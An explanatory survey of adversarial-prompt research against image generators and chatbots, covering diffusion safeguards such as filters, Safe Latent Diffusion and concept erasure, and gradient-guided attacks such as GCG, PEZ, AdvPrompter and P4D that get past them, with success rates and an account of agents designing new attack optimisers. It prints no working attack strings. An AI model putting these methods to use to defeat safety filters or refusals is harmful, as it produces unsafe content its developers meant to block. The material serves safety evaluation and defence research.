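# Gradient-guided search for prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures, and what it owes to language-model red teaming

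## How image generators read prompts and how they are kept from drawing unsafe pictures

A text-to-image model, or image generator, turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned images from the web. The models learn from the violent and sexual material in those collections, so developers add safeguards. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. For an image generator, it mostly means looking for adversarial prompts, which make the model produce what its safeguards should prevent. People can write these prompts by hand, or a computer can search for them. If the computer has the model's weights, it can guide the search by computing derivatives that estimate how each change of wording would affect a score. Researchers developed this gradient-guided search on language models and later applied it to image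 generators.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is an open image generator whose early versions serve as the test subject in much of this research. It uses latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Given a prompt such as "a French horn on a wooden table", the software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then turns the tokens into embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents them. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs to place pictures and their captions in one shared space (*oboro*, 2025). The embedding of "French horn" therefore lies near the embeddings of photographs of French horns. Several safeguards and several attacks depend on this property.

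The picture begins as random noise. To save computation, the generator works on a compressed grid of numbers, called the latent, instead of on pixels. A network called the noise predictor estimates the noise in the latent, and the program removes part of that estimate. These two steps repeat, typically for about fifty rounds. A decoder then expands the latent into a full picture in a single pass.

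The prompt influences every denoising step through cross-attention layers. These layers compare each position in the latent with each token's embedding, and the closer the match, the more that token contributes at that position. For example, a region where brass tubing is forming can draw heavily on "French" and "horn" and hardly at all on "wooden".

Training consists of guessing noise. Developers compress a captioned image, add noise that they have drawn themselves, and adjust the network until it can tell what they added. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise:

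$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training image and $y$ is its caption. The time step $t$, chosen at random during training, sets how much noise is added, and $z_t$ is the compressed image with that much noise. The true noise $\epsilon$ is drawn from a normal distribution. The text encoder $\tau$ turns the caption into embeddings $\tau(y)$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise predictor with weights $\theta$. The double bars with the exponent denote the sum of the squared differences, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, captions, noise and time steps.

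Someone who has the model's weights can also use this loss to compute how the prediction error would change if the prompt's embeddings changed while the weights stayed fixed. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) and *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) both base their searches for adversarial prompts on errors of this kind.

One more piece of arithmetic matters for the safeguards. Developers drop the caption from some training examples, so the network also learns to estimate noise with no prompt at all. During generation the program makes both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

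$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

Here $c$ stands for the embeddings of the user's prompt, and $s$ is a guidance scale, usually well above 1. The time step is omitted for brevity. The difference in the large brackets acts as a direction toward "a French horn on a wooden table", and a larger $s$ pushes the picture further that way.

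Newer generators keep this outline but change the parts. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 add a second text encoder, T5, to CLIP, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) uses a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters. All three replace the older convolutional noise predictor with a transformer. Older models are trained to predict only the noise, while the flow-matching models that Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) describe in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* are trained to predict the difference between the noise and the clean latent.

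### Safeguards along the way

A prompt filter acts first, on the text alone. The simplest kind is a blacklist, which would reject the example prompt if "horn" were on it. Another kind measures perplexity, or how improbable a text is under a language model. Token-by-token search tends to produce gibberish, which has high perplexity. Commercial services use trained classifiers. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes classifiers that block a request before it reaches the image model. Production systems also commonly use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, as Abdulrahman and colleagues note, so the generator may receive different tokens from the ones a tester types.

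Filters that look for bad words miss many prompts that lead to unsafe pictures. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected thousands of real users' prompts that were likely to yield inappropriate pictures. A toxicity scorer marked 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the full set as inappropriate.

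The next safeguards work during generation by changing the guidance calculation. A negative prompt is text, supplied by a developer or user, describing what should stay out of the picture. The program uses the noise estimate for that text in place of the usual no-prompt estimate, so guidance pushes the picture away from the unwanted content. This method is imprecise and tends to change the whole picture.

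Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method that Schramowski and colleagues proposed, makes three estimates per round: one with no prompt, one with the user's prompt and one with a fixed safety text of twenty words and phrases such as "violence" and "theft". It then subtracts a correction $\gamma$ inside the guidance bracket:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\big), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

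The embeddings of the safety text are $c_S$. The factor $\mu$ varies across the entries of the latent. It is zero where the estimate for the user's prompt exceeds the estimate for the safety text by at least a set threshold, and elsewhere it scales the correction up. This is meant to change only the parts of the picture that are heading towards the unsafe concept. A warm-up period leaves the first rounds uncorrected so that the composition can form, and a momentum term strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way.

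SLD comes in four strengths. The weakest waits fifteen rounds before it intervenes, while the strongest starts at once and uses a far looser threshold. On the same set of prompts, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 39% without SLD to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% as the strength rose. A negative prompt reduced it to 18%. Schramowski and colleagues suspected that most of the remaining 9% were false alarms by the classifiers. SLD is easy to add because it needs no retraining, but anyone who runs an open model can just as easily skip the extra step.

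That weakness motivated concept erasure, which retrains the generator so that it no longer draws a given thing, style or kind of content. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only the concept's name. It starts with two copies of the generator and freezes one of them. To erase "French horn", the frozen copy makes two noise estimates for a half-finished picture, one with the words and one without. The other copy then learns to answer the words "French horn" with this target:

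$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)\big)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the weights of the frozen copy, $x_t$ is the half-finished picture, $c$ now stands for the concept, and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is the guidance formula except for the minus sign, so after a thousand training steps, a request for a French horn steers the picture away from French horns. The model itself generates the half-finished pictures, so the developer doesn't have to collect any.

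The effect of the training depends on which weights it changes. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the noise predictor. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt contains his name and leaves other painters' styles largely intact. ESD-u changes the noise predictor's other layers and suppresses a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it, which makes it better suited to removing nudity or whole classes of object.

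Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-u by erasing ten kinds of object, one per model, and running an image classifier on the pictures each model produced. The classifier recognised 99.6% of French horns before erasure and 0.4% after. Churches were harder to erase, and recognition fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, partly because the training removed crosses but left the buildings. Erasing one object also makes the model worse at drawing others. In the model without French horns, recognition of the other nine objects fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. Raising $\eta$ strengthens both effects. In models with nudity erased, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%.

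The paper said that users could not circumvent erasure even if they had the model's weights. That is fair when erasure is compared with a filter that anyone can switch off. But the object tests used only one plain sentence, "an image of a" followed by the object's name. A low success rate on such sentences doesn't show whether some other string of tokens would make the model draw a French horn again. Most white-box research on erased models tests whether such strings exist.

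The last safeguard is a checker on the finished picture. Stable Diffusion shipped with an undocumented one, and *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reconstructed how it works from the code. The checker computes the picture's CLIP embedding, compares it with seventeen stored embeddings of unsafe concepts, and withholds the picture if any of them is too close. The code also treats three "special care" concepts as particularly sensitive. The developers published the embeddings but not the words behind them. This secrecy offers little protection, because users can delete the check from their own copy. Users of a hosted service can't remove its checks. OpenAI runs a monitor over both the inputs and the generated picture before the user sees anything. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the same foundations with further safeguards added.

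### What the tester can see

In white-box testing, the tester can read the target model's weights and compute gradients through it. Zhang and colleagues use this access to find three to five tokens that, placed in front of an ordinary prompt, make an erased model produce the erased content again. In black-box testing, the tester can only send prompts and look at what comes back. Surrogate testing falls between the two. The tester optimises prompts on an open model, which may be a complete generator or just a text encoder such as CLIP, and then tries them on another target. This works only if the prompts transfer, meaning that they succeed on a model they were not optimised for.

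White-box and black-box tests show different things. A successful white-box attack on ESD shows that the weights can still draw the erased concept, which matters to anyone who plans to publish those weights. It is weak evidence about a hosted service, where the same prompt would also have to pass a text filter and an image checker. A black-box test of the service covers the model, the text filter and the image checker together, but a refusal may not show which of them caused it.

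### The usual prompts and judges

Red-teaming studies in this field usually start from the prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected, known as I2P, for "inappropriate image prompts". They searched a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures for each of 26 keywords and phrases, and kept the prompts behind up to 250 of the closest pictures for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. None of the prompts were written to attack a safeguard. Studies typically take a subset, often the prompts that a particular safeguard already handles, and try to modify them until the safeguard fails. Their attack success rates, the shares of attempts counted as successes, therefore depend on the subset they chose.

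They also depend on the judge, which is the classifier, model or person that decides whether a picture counts as unsafe. Two automatic judges are used repeatedly, NudeNet and Q16. NudeNet detects exposed parts of the body. Q16 covers a wider range and is named after a question about offensive content in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) built Q16 by tuning CLIP on pictures that people in the United States had rated from immoral to moral, so it flags pictures that resemble the low-rated ones. The rated pictures included almost no nudity, so Schramowski and colleagues ran both judges and counted a picture as unsafe if either one flagged it.

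Studies can apply different rules to the same classifier's output. Using NudeNet, Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals, while Gandikota and colleagues also counted several other body parts. NudeNet and Q16 both make errors too, and Q16 errs mainly by flagging harmless pictures.

### Two methods named AutoPrompt

Two unrelated methods in this literature are called AutoPrompt. The more recent one, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), is abbreviated to APT and attacks image generators. A language model proposes endings for a harmless prompt, the target generates pictures from the resulting prompts, and CLIP scores how close the pictures are to unsafe examples. The best endings then become training data for the language model. APT is a black-box method because it needs only pictures from its target, not gradients.

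The older *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) tested what language models had already learned, and did not deal with pictures or safety. A clumsily worded question can hide what a model has learned, so the researchers used gradients to choose the words instead of writing the prompts by hand. With the best resulting prompt, a string of words that no person would have thought to write, a language model with no further training judged whether film reviews were favourable with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a prompt the researchers had written themselves.

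## Gradient-guided prompt search on language models

Shin and colleagues used gradients to choose words, which is harder than using them to alter a photograph. A program can raise or lower each pixel value in a photograph slightly. The gradient of the loss shows which changes help, so the program takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Words can't be changed in small steps. The model represents "horn" and "trumpet" by embeddings, but the points between them generally don't correspond to any token, so someone who can only type text can't send such a point to the model.

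Trying every word is too slow. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, there are 600,000 ways to change a single token, and each test requires a run of the model. Researchers avoid this in two ways. They use the gradient to rank the possible swaps and test only the most promising, or they adjust the embedding continuously, as they would the pixels of a picture, and replace it with that of the nearest token. Researchers later used both methods to attack image generators.

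### Ranking swaps with a gradient

The ranking uses a linear approximation. If $e$ is the embedding of the current token and $e'$ is the embedding of a possible replacement, then

$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e)^\top \nabla_e L$$

One forward pass through the model gives the loss $L$, and one backward pass gives its gradient $\nabla_e L$. Estimating the effect of any replacement then takes only a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results.

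In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used this estimate to fool a classifier that read news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four subjects. Changing one letter of "mood" in a report about the South African township of Soweto switched the classifier's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. Most articles needed several changes, and the best first change isn't always part of the best combination, so they used beam search, keeping ten partly edited versions of the text and computing a new gradient for each before the next edit. This fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only its high-confidence mistakes. The changes barely affected people, whose median accuracy at sorting the articles fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

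Swapping whole words was much less effective, because Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, to preserve the sentence's meaning. Under those rules they could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 examples, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the requirement to preserve meaning and looked for a short string that would push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text it was added to. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples to pick candidate tokens for each position, then worked through the positions from left to right, using beam search and the true loss to choose among the candidates. In one test, on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word to the second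 sentence cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence did follow. In another test, a trigger found on a small version of GPT-2, an early text generator, also made a larger version produce racist text.

AutoPrompt put the same search to its harmless use of probing what a language model had learned. Shin and colleagues searched for tokens that made the right answer more probable, and shortlisted candidates for one position at a time:

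$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k}\left[\, \mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^\top \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) \,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ is the embedding of token $w$, and $y$ is the right answer. The gradient is the derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to the embedding at the chosen position. The current token's embedding doesn't appear because it would change every candidate's score by the same amount. Making the shortlist takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass. The program then runs the model $k$ more times, once with each candidate, and keeps the best prompt. For film reviews, Shin and colleagues tried shortlists of 10 and 100.

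The film-review result, 91.4% on the standard SST-2 test set, came from the language model RoBERTa. The researchers also tested factual knowledge by having BERT, a similar model, fill in the missing word of a statement. With seven searched tokens in the prompt, BERT's top prediction was correct for 43.3% of the facts (precision-at-1). Handwritten prompts scored 31.1%, and the best earlier method that used one prompt per type of fact scored 34.1%. The search could inflate its score by putting common answers into the prompt, so the researchers banned proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training data. They also warned that AutoPrompt is "sometimes brittle", because it makes a series of greedy choices in an enormous space of phrases.

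### Why the best-ranked swap can be the worst

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show why the program has to test its shortlist. Suppose that the loss at a point $(x, y)$ is

$$L(x, y) = (x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2$$

so that the ideal embedding would be $(1, 1)$, where no token happens to lie. The current token is at $(0, 0)$, with a loss of 2 and a gradient of $(-2, -2)$. Three other tokens could replace it:

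| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | −3 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| B | (3, 1) | −8 | +2 | 4 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | −1 | −0.75 | 1.25 |

The estimate ranks B first by a wide margin, but B doubles the loss. The estimated loss for B falls from 2 to −6, which is impossible because a sum of squares can't be negative. The gradient gives the slope at the starting point, but B is so far away that the slope reverses on the way there. In this example, the estimate's error equals the squared distance of the jump: 1.25 for A, 10 for B and 0.25 for C.

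A program that simply picked the top-ranked token, B, would make the prompt worse, but one that tested the top two would find A. The gradient therefore only has to be accurate enough to put a useful token on the shortlist.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned this kind of search against chatbots that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, leaves the request as it is and adds a suffix, which had 20 tokens in their main experiments. A harmful answer can take many forms, so they needed a simpler target for the loss. They chose an agreeable opening that repeats the request, reasoning that a model that has started to comply will probably continue. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

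$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

The prompt, including the suffix, is $x_{1:n}$, and $x^\star$ stands for the $H$ tokens of the opening.

At each step, a backward pass provides a shortlist of 256 replacements for each of the suffix's 20 positions, for a total of 5,120 swaps. The program draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting prompt and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, which meant testing 256,000 prompts.

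The main change from AutoPrompt looks minor. AutoPrompt chooses a position first and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG tests swaps at all positions and takes the best. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per step and ran them on two open chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Task | Chatbot | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output an exact harmful string | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
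| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Comply with a request, using a suffix made for it | Vicuna-7B | 95% | 99% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45% | 56% |
| Comply with new requests, using one shared suffix | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |

Each percentage is out of 100 strings or requests. The shared suffix came from a search over 25 other requests. A string counted as a success only if the model reproduced it exactly, while a request counted if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes took human judgment to decide.

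GCG's advantage is largest where the task is hard. On ordinary requests to Vicuna, AutoPrompt already succeeded almost every time, which left little room for improvement. On Llama-2, surprisingly, the shared suffix succeeded more often on requests it had not been optimised for (84%) than individual suffixes did on the requests they were optimised for (56%). A suffix optimised for one request may make a particular opening likely without making the model comply, and this is less likely to happen when the suffix has to work for 25 requests. The suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots they had not been optimised for, though success rates varied widely.

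### Optimising between the tokens

The alternative to ranking swaps is to let the embeddings move freely and convert them to tokens. Converting only once, at the end, tends to ruin the prompt, because a good embedding may be far from any token. If the search instead converts after every step and the step is small, the nearest token is still the old one, so the search makes no progress.

Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoided both problems with a method called PEZ. It keeps a free copy of the prompt's embeddings, $\mathbf{P}$, alongside a copy snapped to the nearest tokens, $\mathbf{P}'$. Each step computes the gradient at the snapped copy but applies it to the free one:

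$$\mathbf{P}' = \text{Proj}_{\mathbf{E}}(\mathbf{P}), \qquad \mathbf{P} \leftarrow \mathbf{P} - \gamma\, \nabla_{\mathbf{P}'} \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{P}')$$

$\text{Proj}_{\mathbf{E}}$ replaces each embedding with its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, and $\gamma$ is the step size.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the free copy starts at $(0.5, 0.1)$. The nearest token is C, where the gradient is $(-1, -2)$. With a step size of 0.25, the free copy moves to $(0.75, 0.6)$. The nearest token is now A, so the search has reached the best of the three tokens without trying B.

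A smaller step size shows why the free copy matters. With a step size of 0.1, the free copy moves first to $(0.6, 0.3)$, which is still nearest to C, and then to $(0.7, 0.5)$, which is nearest to A. A search that returned to C after each step would never leave it, because one step of that size is too short to bring the search closer to another point.

Wen and colleagues designed PEZ partly for image generators. Given a picture, they searched for a prompt whose CLIP text embedding was close to the picture's CLIP embedding, using the loss

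$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{P}, x) = 1 - \mathcal{S}(f(\mathbf{P}), g(x))$$

where $f$ is the text encoder, $g$ is the image encoder, $x$ is the picture and $\mathcal{S}$ is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The gradient goes only through CLIP, which is far cheaper than going through the noise predictor. The prompts nevertheless worked on Stable Diffusion 2, because it used the same text encoder.

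The researchers generated pictures from the prompts and used a different, larger CLIP model to measure the pictures' similarity to the originals. On pictures from the web collection LAION, PEZ scored 0.697 with eight tokens. A popular tool that combines a captioning model with a large bank of artists' names and stock phrases scored 0.707 with about 77 tokens, but only 0.539 when limited to eight. PEZ worked best with about 16 tokens. Longer prompts kept lowering the loss on CLIP without making the generated pictures more similar, because the search had begun to fit peculiarities of CLIP's image encoder, which is not used to generate pictures.

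The researchers also used PEZ to get around a word filter. The image service Midjourney had banned a word to protect a famous copyrighted photograph. PEZ found a prompt that reproduced the photograph without using the word, and when the researchers banned more words, it found other prompts that avoided those too.

PEZ did much worse against chatbots. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, it failed to make either Vicuna or Llama-2 produce any of the target harmful strings exactly. When it optimized a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded on 11% of requests to Vicuna and none to Llama-2. Part of the reason is probably that many prompts produce roughly the right picture, and a prompt that gets closer scores better, while a chatbot's refusal gives the search much less information about how to improve the prompt.

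### Training a model to write the suffixes

GCG has to search from scratch for every new suffix, and the result is gibberish that a perplexity filter can catch. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained a language model to write readable suffixes instead. Their loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \ell_{\text{target}}(y \mid x, q) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{readable}}(q \mid x)$$

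Here $x$ is the request, $q$ the suffix and $y$ the agreeable opening. The first term is low when the target chatbot is likely to begin its reply with that opening. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is low when an ordinary language model assigns the suffix a high probability as a continuation of the request.

During training, AdvPrompter builds a suffix one token at a time. It proposes 48 possible next tokens, the program computes the loss with each, and a few of the more promising partial suffixes go on to the next round. The researchers then fine-tune AdvPrompter on the finished suffixes so that its next proposals are better, and the two steps repeat. APT uses a similar loop against image generators.

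This search needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. Paulus and colleagues concluded that gradients aren't crucial for finding adversarial prompts, especially readable ones. The toy example makes this plausible, because if the program tests every candidate anyway, a language model can supply the shortlist as well as a gradient can.

Once trained, AdvPrompter writes a suffix in one or two seconds, while the older methods take at least 20 minutes to find one. Training takes about 16 hours on two GPUs for a target with seven billion parameters, so on these figures AdvPrompter saves time overall after roughly fifty suffixes.

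The gain in success is less clear than the gain in speed. On new requests to Vicuna-7B, at least one of ten AdvPrompter suffixes worked 87.5% of the time, against 82.7% for shared GCG suffixes. With a single try, AdvPrompter succeeded 33.4% of the time and GCG 36.7%. AdvPrompter's advantage is that nine more tries take almost no extra time. Its suffixes were also far more readable, with an average perplexity of 12 compared with more than 91,000 for GCG.

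Those success rates come from keyword matching, which counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of typical refusal phrases. Paulus and colleagues found that this method missed some answers that apologised and then gave harmful information, and wrongly counted some that agreed politely and then discussed something harmless. When GPT-4 scored the answers instead, the ten-try figures fell to 72.8% for AdvPrompter and 69.0% for GCG.

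Attack success rates are hard to compare across papers, as the Llama-2 results show. Zou and colleagues reported 84% for a shared GCG suffix on new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Paulus and colleagues measured 1.0% for the same method on a 7B Llama-2 chatbot, or 2.1% with ten tries. Their keyword judge is unlikely to explain the gap, since it was generally more lenient than GPT-4. Details of the set-up, such as the template around the user's text, may matter more.

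AdvPrompter's speed also makes it useful for defence. Paulus and colleagues used it to generate 2,000 adversarial prompts, paired them with refusals and fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on the pairs. The share of requests on which at least one of six suffixes worked fell from 81.8% to 3.8%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed. But the 3.8% was measured with the AdvPrompter they had trained before fine-tuning Vicuna. After they trained it further against the fine-tuned model, its success rate rose to about a third of the original.

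### Newer white-box optimisers

Much of the later work makes GCG's search more efficient. *Mask-GCG* (2025) describes several such changes, including using a small draft model to speed up the choice of candidates, carrying over part of the previous gradients and replacing several tokens at once. Its own method learns which tokens in a suffix have little effect and removes them.

Other changes deal directly with the problem of candidate B. *Faster-GCG* (2024) adds a penalty based on the distance between tokens. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that a dot product combines how well a jump lines up with the downhill direction and how long the jump is, so GCG can favour long jumps that are badly aimed. It proposes giving priority to direction. In the toy example, A lines up best with the downhill direction (cosine 0.95, against 0.89 for B and 0.71 for C), so ranking by direction alone would have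 put it first.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) skips the backward pass and ranks candidates with a predicted gradient, but still uses the true loss to choose among them. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) keeps the GCG-style search, but runs many short searches and selects which of the resulting suffixes to continue.

A better search doesn't help much if the loss measures the wrong thing. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example in which GCG raised the probability of the agreeable opening above 60%, and the chatbot Gemma then completed the answer harmlessly. They replaced the fixed opening with a score for whole answers:

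$$\tilde{x}^* = \underset{\tilde{x}}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(Y \mid \tilde{x})}\left[\text{Reward}(y, \tilde{x})\right]$$

The program samples a few answers $y$ to the current prompt $\tilde{x}$, and a judge model rates how harmful each one is. The search then makes answers that are more harmful than average more likely and less harmful ones less likely. With GCG's other settings unchanged, this roughly doubled its success rate on Llama 3 8B. Against a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers, success rose from 2% with the usual loss to 50%, so testing with the usual loss alone would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

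The same weakness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judging an answer by its opening words gives much higher success rates than having GPT-4o judge its meaning. GCG also succeeded less often on larger models.

By 2026, AI agents were designing these optimisers. In *Claudini* (2026), agents such as Claude Code received 33 published methods with their results, wrote new variants, tested them on a fixed computing budget and tried again. One target was an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful queries that the agents hadn't seen, the best published method got past it 47.5% of the time and the best new one 80%.

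In a second experiment, the agents developed their methods on the task of making small models output random tokens. The best of these methods succeeded in every test against a 70-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to ignore instructions planted in its input. The best earlier method, with automatically tuned settings, succeeded in 82% of tests.

Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known techniques. One of the two best methods built on a continuous relaxation, in the same broad family as PEZ, so PEZ's poor results in 2023 didn't rule out this approach for language models. Tuning alone also helped the older methods a great deal, cutting the strongest published method's loss on the random-token exercise from 3.78 to 1.70. A new attack can therefore look like a real advance only because its inventors compared it with an older one left at its default settings.

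## Experiments with full access to the image generator

PEZ computes its gradient through the text encoder only, so it can't test ESD, which retrains the noise predictor. A prompt whose CLIP embedding is very close to those of French horn photographs may still produce no French horn on the erased model. To find prompts that do produce one, the search has to measure how the retrained noise predictor responds, so the gradient has to pass through it.

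The two methods that work this way, Prompting4Debugging (P4D) by Chin and colleagues and UnlearnDiffAtk by Zhang and colleagues, both need white-box access. Both are still standard tests. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026), which proposes a new erasure method, uses them as its two white-box attacks.

### Matching an unrestricted model

P4D needs two generators: the safeguarded one and a plain one that still draws the forbidden thing. It starts from a prompt $P$ that yields, say, a French horn on the plain model but not on the safeguarded one. The plain model draws the picture. The program compresses it to a latent $z$ and adds noise to get $z_t$. Both networks then estimate the noise in $z_t$, the plain one from the original prompt and the safeguarded one from a candidate prompt $P^*$. The loss is the squared difference between their estimates:

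$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P4D}}(c^*) = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c^*) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of the plain and safeguarded models, $c$ contains the embeddings of the original prompt, and $c^*$ contains those of the candidate prompt after snapping to real tokens. Only the candidate prompt changes during the search, and P4D updates it the same way PEZ does.

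This loss compares one noise estimate with another, although the tester cares about the finished picture. The substitution works because generation repeats one small calculation. With a deterministic sampler, each new latent is a weighted sum of the current latent and the noise estimate $\hat\epsilon_t$:

$$z_{t-1} = a_t z_t + b_t\,\hat\epsilon_t$$

The weights $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the time step, so two models that start from the same latent and make the same estimate at every step reach the same finished latent, which the decoder turns into the same picture. Comparing finished pictures would mean sending the gradient back through all 25 denoising steps that Chin and colleagues used, whereas P4D's gradient passes through the noise predictor once.

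The argument guarantees the same picture only if the estimates agree exactly at every step, and in practice they differ a little. Classifier-free guidance then multiplies any error in the prompted estimate by the guidance scale, 7.5 by default, and an error at one step shifts the latent from which the next step begins. So besides using the loss, Chin and colleagues generated a picture from the current prompt every 50 updates and kept the prompt if its picture resembled the original more closely than any earlier one had. A full search of 3,000 updates, including these checks, took 20 to 30 minutes on two GPUs.

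P4D has two versions. P4D-N builds a 16-token prompt from scratch. P4D-K keeps the original prompt and inserts an adjustable token after every third token, so the result is easier to read.

### What the gradient adds

Chin and colleagues tested only prompts that failed to produce the forbidden content on the safeguarded model but succeeded on the plain one. They made three pictures from each original prompt, and three from its optimised version after the search, and counted a prompt as unsafe if any of its three pictures was. Every success therefore began as a prompt that the safeguard had handled, but the success rates describe only this selected group, not I2P as a whole. The nudity tests started from 854 prompts and kept between 112 and 361, depending on the safeguard.

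| Nudity tests | ESD | SLD-MAX | SLD-STRONG | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts tested | 361 | 204 | 112 | 209 |
| 16 random tokens | 0.95% | 8.21% | 10.55% | 2.64% |
| P4D-N | 50.65% | 25.67% | 34.03% | 25.44% |
| Original prompt plus random tokens | 14.13% | 22.94% | 23.12% | 18.24% |
| P4D-K | 47.19% | 38.69% | 37.84% | 20.36% |
| Either version of P4D | 66.58% | 52.66% | 55.29% | 40.98% |

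SLD-MAX and SLD-STRONG are the two strongest settings of Safe Latent Diffusion. The last row counts a prompt if either version of the search succeeded on it, so the tester gets two searches per prompt. The gain over a single search is large, which means the two versions often succeed on different prompts.

ESD handled the most prompts safely before the search but failed on the largest share of them afterwards. Chin and colleagues suggest that its retraining may only break the link between certain words and the unwanted content, so that other words can still produce it.

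The rows with random tokens help isolate what the gradient contributes. Inserting random tokens into the original prompt measures how often a safeguard fails merely because the wording has changed. On ESD that happened for 14.13% of prompts, while P4D-K reached 47.19%. With a negative prompt, random insertion succeeded 18.24% of the time and P4D-K 20.36%, a difference of about four prompts out of 209, which could easily be chance. The gradient helps more against negative prompts when the search has to build a prompt from nothing, succeeding 25.44% of the time compared with 2.64% for random strings. On SLD-MAX, shuffling the words of the original prompt worked 27.74% of the time, slightly better than P4D-N.

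This comparison overstates P4D's advantage, because it sets the best of 60 checked prompts against a single random draw. Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer one on ESD, with 142 nudity prompts. They gave random text 40 tries, to match the number of optimisation steps in their other attacks. With no attack, 20.42% of the prompts produced nudity. Random text raised this to 57.75%, P4D to 69.71% and UnlearnDiffAtk to 76.05%. Someone typing random tokens and checking the images could therefore have achieved two thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's gain. The gradient still helps, but much less than the rise from 14% to 47% suggests.

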